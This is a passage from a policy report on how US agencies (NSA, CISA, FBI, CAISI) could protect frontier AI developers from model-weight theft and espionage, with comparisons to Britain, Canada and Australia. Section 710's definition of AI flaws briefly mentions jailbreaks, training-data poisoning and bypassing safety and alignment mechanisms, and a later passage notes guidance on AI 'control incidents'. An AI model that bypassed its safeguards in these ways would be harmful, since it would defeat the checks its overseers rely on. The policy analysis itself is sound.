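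The 2015 act makes the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, the main entry point for companies' reports to the government. A developer that sent a new discovery straight to the NSA might not get the act's full protection from lawsuits, although the act makes an exception for follow-up conversations about indicators already shared. Section 701 would keep a company's submissions confidential and preserve its trade secrets, but it contains no protection from lawsuits or antitrust law. Companies in the pilot's group exchanges would still depend on the 2015 act for those protections, so the pilot would work less well if the act expired.

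Distillation may fall partly outside the act, whose definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely" breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence. Chinese companies did more than break terms when they used fake accounts, hidden proxies and stolen credentials, and many bought access through commercial rather than consumer agreements. A customer who openly copied a model's answers, against the seller's terms, would be harder to fit within the definition. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that the present definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that he would "absolutely" add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

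Congress has had trouble keeping the act in force. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, during a fight over government funding, and the protections lapsed. A funding bill that autumn revived them until 30 January 2026, and the House then backed an extension to 30 September (FDD, 2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Congress moved the date again in September, to 11 December. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses.

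On 8 December, three days before the deadline, the House introduced a stopgap bill that would extend the act again and fund the government until 19 March, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The act is still in force, but it will lapse again unless Congress passes that bill or another one in time.

Most of the opposition comes from Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about the agency CISA and its past work on disinformation. The Trump administration shares some of his criticism of the agency but wants a straightforward extension. The House included a ten-year renewal in its version of the defence bill, but the Senate did not, according to Starks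 (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

The deadlock may ease in 2027, when Democrats will take over the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

It isn't clear how much harm the uncertainty has done. In November 2026, 35 business groups told Congress that AI had "collapsed" the time between someone finding a software flaw and using it, so defenders needed legal certainty to share information fast. Starks lists the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable among the signatories. These groups would probably value the protection against lawsuits highly because their members benefit from it. Daniel, whose organisation handles such information every day, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged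 new organisations from starting.

That could affect AI developers more than most companies. A bank that has exchanged threat data for fifteen years has the staff and habits to keep doing so through a short lapse. A developer still deciding whether to join an exchange might wait until its lawyers know that the protections won't soon expire.

Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA and blamed lower "staffing and dollars". A permanent law wouldn't fix that, because companies with full legal protection would still learn little from the government if nobody there had time to write the warnings.

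### A sharing centre for AI

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects members' reports of attacks and passes on warnings. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

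Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described what Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA officials says* (2026) calls an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it. Agencies were circulating a draft memo on how to set up the centre, but the memo had no completion date. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later feel they had to create a "separate, parallel group".

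Some companies may think the new centre would duplicate an existing one. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, responded to the plan with an article called *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping the work, but its argument is sensible for ordinary hacking, since a stolen password at an AI developer looks much like a stolen password anywhere else. Distillation is a better reason for a specialised group, because only companies that sell access to models have the relevant records.

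The administration moved faster on a related project, Gold Eagle, which it launched in July 2026. Gold Eagle is a clearing house that collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs. The plan brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But the developers are included mostly because their models are good at finding flaws in other people's software. Gold Eagle could protect a developer indirectly by getting a flaw fixed in software the developer uses, but it isn't designed to warn the developer that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model weights.

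SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection is a serious concern because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a spy.

The table sets out the main ways in which threat information could reach developers.

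| Channel | Who would send or organise it | Which AI companies could take part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 701 pilot | NSA | Those that serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department | Proposed in the Senate bill |
| Counterintelligence briefings | FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Any, as well as researchers | Directed in a committee report |
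| 2015 sharing act | Companies themselves, and Homeland Security | Any | In force until 11 December unless Congress extends it |
| AI sharing centre | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the White House cyber office | Not settled | No launch date when officials last described it, in February |

### What earlier programmes achieved

The closest precedent for section 701 is a Defense Department pilot that began in 2011. The NSA gave secret signatures to the internet providers of defence contractors that had volunteered. Signatures are patterns that identify malicious software or hostile addresses, and the providers used them to filter the contractors' incoming email and stop the contractors' computers from connecting to hostile sites. The contractors never saw the signatures, so the NSA could protect many employees without giving each of them a clearance.

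Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the department. The Washington Post reported in January 2012 that, according to the study, the pilot identified 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two were detected using NSA data that the companies didn't already have. The companies could have detected the other 50 without the NSA's help.

Two out of 52 is about four per cent, which is disappointing for an agency with the NSA's budget. But that figure counts each case equally, and a single warning that stopped a state from stealing the plans of a fighter aircraft could have justified the cost of the whole programme. The figure also comes from the pilot's early months. The government thought the idea was good enough to continue, and in 2013 President Obama ordered its extension to critical infrastructure companies.

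The contractors in the pilot were big companies that had skilled security teams and had exchanged threat data with the Pentagon for years, so it was hard to tell them anything new. The largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also have strong security teams and can buy reports from private security firms. If the NSA sent them a large feed of addresses, much of it would probably be redundant too.

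In 2011 the NSA supplied patterns for machines to match. Section 701, however, would also let it tell a company who was planning an attack and why, which is much harder information to buy. Filtering by internet providers would catch less now, because encryption hides the contents of most traffic from them and attackers can change addresses within hours.

The government's biggest experiment with automatic sharing has done worse. Under the 2015 act, CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, in which participants' computers send and receive indicators without a person reading each one. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared by participants fell by 93 per cent from 2020 to 2022.

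Much of the fall happened because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about moving data from its own system. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants that would supply data. In 2020, the same office had reported that participants often received an address without enough context to tell why it was dangerous or what to do about it.

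This service is a poor match for what section 701 proposes, because it sends large amounts of unclassified data to anyone who joins, whereas the NSA would choose a small group and write for it. But a small group could be even more vulnerable to losing a contributor. If four developers supplied most of the evidence about distillation and one left after a quarrel with the government, the others could miss a large part of a campaign. Like the service's data, the NSA's reports could also lack context, since removing the source from a report can easily remove the explanation that made it useful.

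The NSA's free services for military contractors are a third precedent, and in some respects the most encouraging. The agency gives contractors threat intelligence, scans their systems for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit, and provides a filter that blocks connections to known hostile sites. Many of the contractors are small firms that would otherwise have little protection. In its annual cybersecurity reviews, the agency measures success largely by how many companies have enrolled and how many connections the filter has blocked.

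Those figures show that companies want the services, but not how many thefts the services prevented. A commercial filter might have blocked most of the same connections. The 2011 study was more informative because it examined what the NSA had added to the companies' own knowledge, and the agency could examine its current services in the same way.

Small AI companies have more in common with these contractors than with Google. A start-up with thirty employees and a valuable training method may not buy commercial threat reports, so it could learn something even from an unremarkable NSA warning. Section 701 would exclude that start-up unless it had the right government customer, but would admit large developers that already know more.

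The pilot could at least show which companies benefit. Section 701 requires the NSA to evaluate the programme continuously and to report on its effectiveness to the intelligence committees at least 90 days before the programme ends, but it doesn't define effectiveness. A useful report would give the number of warnings that contained information new to the company, the time from interception to delivery, and the number of cases in which the company found an intruder as a result. The NSA would have to record these from the first day, because a developer is unlikely to remember three years later whether it already knew about a particular server.

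## How should the work be divided with civilian agencies?

A developer that received a warning from the NSA, or found an intruder itself, would soon need other help, which might include arresting a spy, advising on rebuilding its servers, or estimating what a thief could do with a stolen model. Those jobs belong mostly to the FBI, CISA and CAISI, and the June memorandum doesn't require any of them to form partnerships with developers.

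### Who does what now

President Obama set the basic division in a 2016 directive on serious cyber incidents. The FBI leads the investigation, gathering evidence and identifying suspects. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victim remove the intruder and warns other organisations with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support, through which the NSA's knowledge would normally reach the FBI and CISA.

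The directive is about break-ins, so it gives no role to CAISI, which tests models. But the FBI and CISA mostly lack CAISI's experience with unreleased models. CAISI's parent, NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The agreements didn't cover every frontier developer.

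DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA was also taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, which grew out of the June executive order. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, think the order raised the NSA and the Treasury to "central oversight roles". CAISI and the NSA could therefore both ask a developer for the same unreleased model.

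### Are AI developers critical infrastructure?

The government organises much of its help for private companies around critical infrastructure. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 listed sixteen sectors and gave each a lead agency that knows the industry. The Treasury leads for banks, the Energy Department for power companies and the Defense Department for military suppliers. CISA leads for several sectors, including information technology, and coordinates the whole system.

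AI is not one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. A frontier developer fits reasonably well into the information technology sector, which would make CISA its lead agency. If it also sells to the Pentagon, it belongs to the defence industrial base too and has a second lead agency. A start-up with no customers yet might not clearly belong to any sector.

The definition of critical infrastructure also fits theft badly. The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) summarises it as covering assets, systems and networks "whose incapacitation or destruction would have a debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety. If hackers shut down a model that hospitals rely on, the harm could meet that test, but if they only copy its weights, the model keeps running and customers don't notice. The sector system is therefore better suited to sabotage than to the theft that section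 6601 is mainly about.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the doubt by making frontier developers a subsector of information technology, as the secretary did in January 2017 when making election systems a subsector of government facilities. The change would mostly bring voluntary benefits, such as priority for CISA's help. It could also bring developers under a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's detailed rule is in force. A new sector for AI seems less useful, since it would include thousands of companies that hold nothing a foreign spy wants.

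### A suspected intrusion

Suppose a developer's security team notices that an engineer's account has been sending training code to an outside server every night. The engineer says she was asleep. Someone may have stolen her password, or she may be lying.

The company will probably call its lawyers and a private security firm first. If it suspects the engineer, it needs the FBI, which can ask a court for a warrant to search her home and email. CISA can help if the cause is a stolen password, and can warn other companies whose staff use the same login software. The 2015 sharing act gives the company some legal protection when it reports the technical details.

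If the attacker's server is abroad, the NSA might recognise it within an hour as belonging to a foreign intelligence service. A big developer may know whom to call at the NSA. In February 2010 The Washington Post reported that Google was arranging for the agency to help analyse a break-in by hackers in China. A small developer with no military contract probably wouldn't know anyone there. A developer that does have a military contract may also have to tell the Pentagon, which requires contractors to report incidents affecting protected defence information within 72 hours.

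If the hackers also took the weights of a model that CAISI has tested, CAISI can tell the other agencies how much that model would help someone plan a cyberattack, and so how urgently they need to act.

By Sunday the FBI, CISA and the NSA may all want the same network logs, and they may give conflicting advice. The FBI might ask the company to leave the account open for two more days to see who collects the code. CISA would more likely advise closing it at once. The NSA might want the server left alone because the agency is secretly reading the hackers' messages on it. The company normally has to choose because it owns the network, but it doesn't know what the agencies know about the hackers.

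The 2016 directive helps a little, because it tells whichever agency hears of an incident first to notify the others. At his Senate hearing, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, likened the agency to 911 (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). But a 911 operator decides whether to send the police or an ambulance, while a developer currently has to do much of the work of deciding which agency it needs. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

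### CISA's staff, budget and leadership

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. Cybersecurity Dive counted at least 998 people who had quit, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere, including 65 whom the government forced to transfer to other agencies. The administration also closed offices that managed CISA's partnerships with businesses, states and foreign allies.

At the start of 2026, CISA's acting director said, "we have the staff that we need." In March his successor, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. By June CISA had about 2,200 employees, against a target of 2,800 and an authorised strength of 3,400, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*. In September about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting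 clearance, agency chief says* (2026). If all of them joined and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,450 employees, still 350 short of its target.

Axios reported that the president's 2027 budget would instead cut as much as $707 million and up to 766 full-time employees from CISA. Rep. Walkinshaw's office put the proposed loss at nearly 900 positions. In August, Walkinshaw and other House Democrats asked Congress's auditors to examine how the earlier cuts had affected CISA's services.

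The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, promised senators an analysis of the gaps. He declined to say whether he supported the loss of 1,000 staff and $385 million, telling Senator Elissa Slotkin that he couldn't comment from outside the agency (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*).

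LoSapio also denied that the Capitol came under attack on 6 January 2021. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then said they would place holds on his nomination, which would make a quick vote difficult. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, notes that this complicates his path before Democrats take over the Senate in January. The Homeland Security secretary told Congress in June that rebuilding CISA's workforce would take about a year or longer after the Senate confirms a director, so even with a confirmation in early 2027, the rebuilding would last until 2028.

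The staff shortage might affect developers most at CISA's regional offices, which work directly with companies. In June, five of the ten regional directors were acting directors, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner wrote that states and industry had reported disrupted services.

CISA has also fallen behind on AI. Axios reported that as of May it hadn't replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, and that it didn't get access to Anthropic's Mythos model when some other agencies did. The lack of access matters less for guarding the model's weights than for understanding what attackers could do with the model.

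Many of these complaints come from Democrats or unnamed industry sources, and some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. But the administration's own hiring plans are a fairly clear admission that the agency is too small.

### Putting CAISI into law

CAISI exists by executive decision, so a president could close it as easily as President Trump renamed it. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

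The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also proposed and then withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap may matter more than the budget, because a few good specialists can contribute a lot to testing a new model.

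The bill would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, emphasizing security. But more money for testing wouldn't give CAISI staff who can remove an intruder from a network. The extra funding would also make CAISI a more attractive target for spies, since the center handles models before their release. S. 4615, the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill, might help protect CAISI from spies by creating a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, which houses the center.

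The agencies can work together when they have time, as they did on the October guidance about AI "control incidents". It covers how to plan for, recognise, triage, contain and report an incident. The NSA recommends it to everyone who uses AI, and particularly to the people who protect military suppliers. Agreeing at short notice on whether to close an engineer's account is much harder than producing a joint document.

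### Can an agency that breaks into computers defend them?

The NSA gets some of its intelligence by exploiting flaws in foreign computers, which often run the same software as American ones. Chinese and American AI developers both train models on Linux servers, often with Nvidia chips. If the NSA found a flaw in the software that manages these servers, it could use it to spy on a Chinese developer or get it fixed to protect American developers. It couldn't do both for long, because a public fix would soon reach the Chinese developer too.

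The June memorandum makes this conflict sharper by asking for more spying on foreign AI as well as more protection for American AI.

In the best-known failure, the NSA reportedly kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix.

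A developer that receives written NSA advice on encrypting its model weights might reasonably want a second opinion. In 2006 NIST approved an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in the method, and NIST withdrew it.

The conflict extends to research. The NSA denied slowing AI down after reports that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused such work under its pressure, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Whatever the NSA decided in this case, an agency that breaks codes has its own reasons to care who learns a new way to break them.

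President Obama's advisers on surveillance recommended in 2013 that the government move the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its attackers and defenders in 2016, partly because it thought each learned from the other.

Keeping offensive and defensive work in the same agency has considerable advantages. People who break into data centres for a living know which alarms administrators ignore and which supplier is easiest to impersonate. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that let attackers make malicious software look trustworthy, and publicly took credit for finding it. A separate defensive agency might never have discovered it. Separation also wouldn't remove the conflict between exploiting flaws and fixing them, because the government would still employ both spies and defenders, and the defenders might not even know that the spies had found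 a flaw.

The argument is strongest for general advice and mock attacks, where the NSA can teach a developer a lot without revealing a source. It is much weaker for flaws the NSA is using, which it has the most reason to keep secret.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public must normally submit it to a board from about ten departments and agencies. The members weigh how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how valuable it is for spying. They can tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret, and they review the secret ones every year.

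The Equities Review Board decides whether the government discloses the software flaws it finds or keeps them secret. Its members include Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury, so the intelligence agencies don't decide alone, but the NSA runs its secretariat. The rules also let the government keep a flaw secret when an agreement with a foreign partner or private seller forbids disclosure. The process is set out in a November 2017 policy document, which a president could change.

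The government has published few results. It disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten that it had reviewed in earlier years, but it didn't say how many it kept secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board usually favours defence.

The ordinary timetable is also slow for an emergency. The secretariat has one business day to tell the members, who have five to respond, and the government aims to notify the maker within another seven. That makes thirteen business days if everybody agrees. If they disagree, the matter goes to the board, which usually meets only monthly but can meet sooner when the need is immediate, as it would have to if hackers were already copying a model.

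### What section 710 would change

The process was developed for ordinary software, and section 710 of S. 4615 would require the NSA's Director to check whether it suits AI. The bill's definition of an AI flaw covers ways to steal or extract a model, poison its training data, or bypass its "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms", so it would include jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its rules.

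Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Director would have to report to the intelligence committees on whether the process can handle such flaws and whether it would send developers too many notices. The second question is sensible because if the NSA found 10,000 prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, a separate notice for each would be useless, while five notices might be enough if the prompts relied on five underlying tricks.

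If the Director decided that the process couldn't handle AI flaws and that these flaws raised public interest questions worth reviewing, the NSA would have 30 days to set up a way to submit them. The Director would make both judgements, so the agency could largely avoid the new work by deciding that AI flaws didn't merit review.

The NSA would probably find it easier to disclose a flaw in a closed model than one in Windows. The American developer can fix its model on its own servers without publishing anything. A Chinese company that trained a copy by distillation may never learn of the fix, and its copy might keep the same weakness. The NSA could then protect the American model and keep exploiting the Chinese one.

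The harder choices will still concern ordinary software, such as the programs that run a training cluster, because someone stealing model weights is more likely to exploit flaws there. Section 710 addresses these choices through a separate briefing, in which the Director would have to tell the committees how many software flaws AI systems are finding and whether faster discovery by outsiders changes the case for disclosure.

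In 2017 RAND researchers estimated that outsiders would find about 6 per cent of a stockpile of secret software flaws within a year. At that rate, if the NSA kept 100 flaws, its rivals or others would find about six of them in a year. If AI raised the rate to 50 per cent, they would find 50. The NSA would lose the use of many of its flaws sooner, and American companies would be in much more danger from the ones it kept.

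Section 710 requires the Director to consult the CIA, the FBI and anyone else the Director considers appropriate. It doesn't name CISA or CAISI, though their work with companies would give them good reason to argue for disclosure. Their omission is a serious weakness in a review of whether the NSA should give up its own tools, and Congress could fix it by naming both. Congress could also connect the review to a bill the House Science Committee approved in June, which would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws.

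### Three ways to divide the work

Congress could put the NSA in charge. The most dangerous attackers are foreign states, and the NSA knows more about their hackers than any civilian agency. Section 6601 and the June memorandum already give it part of the job, so Congress could build on existing relationships. Developers would also talk directly to the analysts who understand the threat, instead of waiting for another agency to pass on an edited version of their findings.

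CISA could lead instead, with the NSA supplying intelligence and specialists. CISA has no spying operations to protect, and its mission already covers private companies without military contracts. It could also help the cloud providers and data-labelling vendors through which hackers might reach a developer, and most of its advice would be unclassified. CISA had already begun this work. In January 2025 it published a playbook, written with AI companies and other agencies, for sharing information about AI security incidents.

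A third option is a joint office with one phone number, where staff from the NSA, FBI, CISA and CAISI sit together and a duty officer decides who responds. Each agency would keep its legal powers, so the FBI could handle the engineer while the NSA looked into the foreign server. The developer would hand over its logs once and get one agreed answer about the account.

| | NSA leads | CISA leads, NSA supports | Joint office |
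|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Excellent on foreign hackers, weaker on recruited employees | Good on ordinary network defence and suppliers, dependent on the NSA for secrets | Covers all of these if the agencies send good people |
| Legal authority | Can spy abroad, but its usual defensive mission covers only government systems and military suppliers | Can help any willing company, but can compel very little | Has only the powers of its members |
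| Trust | Companies and their foreign customers may fear spying | Civilian, but President Trump distrusts it over the 2020 election | Depends on which members can see a company's data |
| Speed | Quick once the NSA agrees to release its intelligence | Needs an extra step between the NSA and the company | One call, but the members may argue |
| Staffing | Big, but in the middle of a reorganisation | Down by a third, and rebuilding | Borrows people from agencies that may be short of them |

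A CISA-led system would probably be the best choice if CISA had enough staff, because the NSA can supply intelligence without running everything else. But protection against the world's most capable spies should not have to wait for a hiring programme that may last into 2028.

The joint office looks better for now, provided that the law names one official who must answer for it. The administration's recent work on software flaws shows the risk of leaving responsibility unclear. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearing house for these flaws, as Alston & Bird explains, but the administration launched Gold Eagle to do this kind of work without naming the agency that would run it day to day. A joint office set up that way could easily become just one more office for developers to contact, and an NSA-led system would be better than a joint office with no one in charge.

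The Senate's proposals would add to the overlap. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to seek five kinds of information from companies, nearly the same five kinds of threat information covered by the NSA's pilot under section 701. A large developer could end up reporting the same break-in to both programmes. The committee encourages the FBI and the counterintelligence centre to use existing ways of sharing information, but doesn't tell them to coordinate with the NSA's pilot. Negotiators could require a single programme with a shared record of what each company has reported, and let the FBI take the cases that involve employees.

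## How do other countries assign this work?

Britain, Canada and Australia each put their public cyber agency inside the intelligence service that spies on foreign communications, whereas the United States divides this work between the NSA and CISA. The three services are, respectively, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). All three services help private companies, but their governing laws don't require them to help any particular company and don't mention AI developers.

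If a developer in one of these countries found its training code going to a foreign server, it could call a single agency, whose staff could investigate the server and advise on repairs. If an employee was to blame, the developer would also need the country's separate security service, which catches spies, and the police, who make the arrests.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
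| Duty or permission to help a company? | Permission | Permission, for systems that a minister has designated | Advice is a general function, but no company has a right to it |
| Must the company consent? | Yes, unless GCHQ has a warrant | Yes, in writing | Usually, but the government can override a critical infrastructure company |
| Who reviews the agency? | A parliamentary committee and a senior judge | A retired judge beforehand, and a review agency afterwards | An inspector-general and a parliamentary committee |
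| Does the law specifically cover AI developers? | No | No, but a minister could designate them | No |

### Britain

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as the public-facing part of GCHQ. Its legal basis is a short clause in the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. The clause lets GCHQ give advice and assistance on protecting information to the armed forces, the government and, "in such cases as it considers appropriate", other organisations and the public. GCHQ may therefore help these last two groups but is not required to.

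Until February 2017, Britain's GCHQ could advise an outside organisation only if the organisation qualified under a procedure set by the prime minister. Parliament removed that requirement, and GCHQ can now help people "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". It could therefore advise an American developer about its London laboratory or its servers in Texas. The NSA's usual defensive mission, by contrast, doesn't automatically cover an American developer.

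Most of the NCSC's help is for any business. The trade association techUK mentions free advice, training and a service called Early Warning in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. A company registers its internet addresses, and the NCSC alerts it if one of them appears in reports of malicious activity, some of which aren't public. Unlike the NSA pilot in section 701, Early Warning doesn't require a company to have a government customer. But an automatic alert about an infected computer is much less useful than a warning that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a particular contractor's login.

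MI5, Britain's domestic security service, advises on protecting people and buildings through its National Protective Security Authority. The authority replaced a body that concentrated on critical infrastructure, and since 2023 it has had a wider remit to help businesses and universities. With the NCSC, it publishes guidance for technology start-ups on risks from staff, investors and foreign travel. Section 6601 doesn't require the NSA to advise on staff. MI5's general function is to protect national security, including from espionage and sabotage, but a start-up can't require MI5 to send an adviser.

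Britain's closest equivalent to section 6601 is a research programme on protecting model weights and other sensitive data. The NCSC runs it with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) invited developers, cloud providers, chip companies and others to write in about the threats and possible defences. The programme may study cryptographic controls on copying weights, ways to detect a thief moving data across the fast links between chips, and hardware that protects data in use, including the weights of a running model.

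Taking part is voluntary. The government asked companies to leave out classified information and sensitive security details, so they couldn't say much about their own weaknesses. It plans to use the replies to choose research topics and technical pilots. The research and pilots could eventually produce better defences than written guidance would, but they won't give developers current information about who is attacking them.

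Parliament has also been working on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would extend regulation to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and designated "critical suppliers", according to the law firm Travers Smith (*The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). In October 2026, the government said it would consider using the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later, it tabled an amendment (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

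Smith criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). She argues that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model, and that the government could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The new powers might push developers to improve their security, but the government has presented them as protection for AI users and hasn't announced a matching duty for GCHQ to help developers.

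Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ and MI5, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how they use surveillance powers. GCHQ doesn't need those powers to give ordinary advice, so the Commissioner has little reason to assess the quality of that advice.

### Canada

Canada has the most detailed rules on consent. Under the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), CSE provides advice and services to protect federal systems and other systems that a minister, normally the defence minister, designates as important to the government. CSE can publish advice without special approval, but it needs an authorization for network activity that would otherwise break another law or intrude on someone's reasonable expectation of privacy, as reading a company's traffic often would.

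A developer that wanted CSE to monitor its network in this way would have to go through five steps:

1. The minister designates the developer's systems, or a class of systems that includes them.
2. The developer asks CSE in writing to do the work.
3. CSE's chief sends the minister a written application that includes the developer's request and the facts that justify it.
4. The minister personally decides whether the work is reasonable and proportionate. CSE may collect only information that it needs to protect the designated systems, and can't keep it longer than reasonably necessary.
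5. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves the authorization in writing. CSE can't start before then.

The authorization lasts up to a year. The minister can extend it by up to another year without the Commissioner's approval, which weakens the independent check on a long operation. Within 90 days after the authorization ends, CSE's chief must report the results to the minister, who sends copies to the Commissioner and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency.

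The Commissioner normally has 30 days to decide, during which hackers could copy a great deal. In an emergency, the minister can authorize up to five days of work without the Commissioner's approval. CSE can apply orally, but the developer's request must be in writing. If a developer whose systems are already designated found intruders on a Friday night, its security chief could email a request, CSE's chief could telephone the minister, and CSE could begin that night. CSE can't use the emergency procedure to enter the network of a company that hasn't asked for help.

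Once the company has agreed, the minister can let CSE acquire any information stored on the company's network or passing through it, within the limits in the authorization. For an AI developer, that could include model weights and customers' conversations. The Act also protects people who assist an authorized operation in good faith from civil and criminal liability, so a developer would have less reason to fear a lawsuit for letting CSE in.

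The Act doesn't list the industries that CSE can help. In a 2024 decision, the Commissioner gives health, energy and telecommunications as examples. The minister could add frontier developers by order, without a vote in Parliament. The usual rules for publishing regulations don't apply to such an order, so the public might not find out about it. Even after a developer is designated, the minister "may" issue an authorization but doesn't have to.

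Canada is also considering Bill C-8, which would let the government force telecom, finance, energy and transport companies to improve their cybersecurity, according to myparliament.ca's *Bill C-8* (2026). That summary doesn't mention AI developers, and the bill was still in committee in April 2026.

### Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, carries out foreign spying, cyber defence and offensive hacking. In *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024), ASD says it gives free technical advice and assistance to Australian organisations that have suffered a cyber incident.

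In Australia, a company that has just lost its model weights might worry that a regulator will use what it tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) against it. The *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* tries to reassure such companies. Before the law changed, ASD had noticed that companies were reporting incidents less often and in less detail, according to Cyber Daily.

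The Act covers information that a company volunteers about an incident, or that ASD gathers with the company's consent. It also covers newly discovered flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Neither ASD nor the government bodies that receive this information from it can pass it on for use in civil or regulatory action against the company. In most court cases, including criminal ones, nobody can use it as evidence against the company.

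The protection is still fairly narrow. ASD can share the information with the police and other intelligence agencies, and a regulator can use its own powers to get the same facts directly from the company. The Act doesn't protect reports that other laws require, although Cyber Daily noted that reporting fell most among critical infrastructure operators, which have to make such reports.

The ban on regulatory use also protects only the company that supplied the information or consented to its collection. If an Australian developer reported that hackers had got in through a data-labelling vendor, the authorities could apparently use the report to investigate the vendor. The vendor might then be less willing to help the developer find out what happened.

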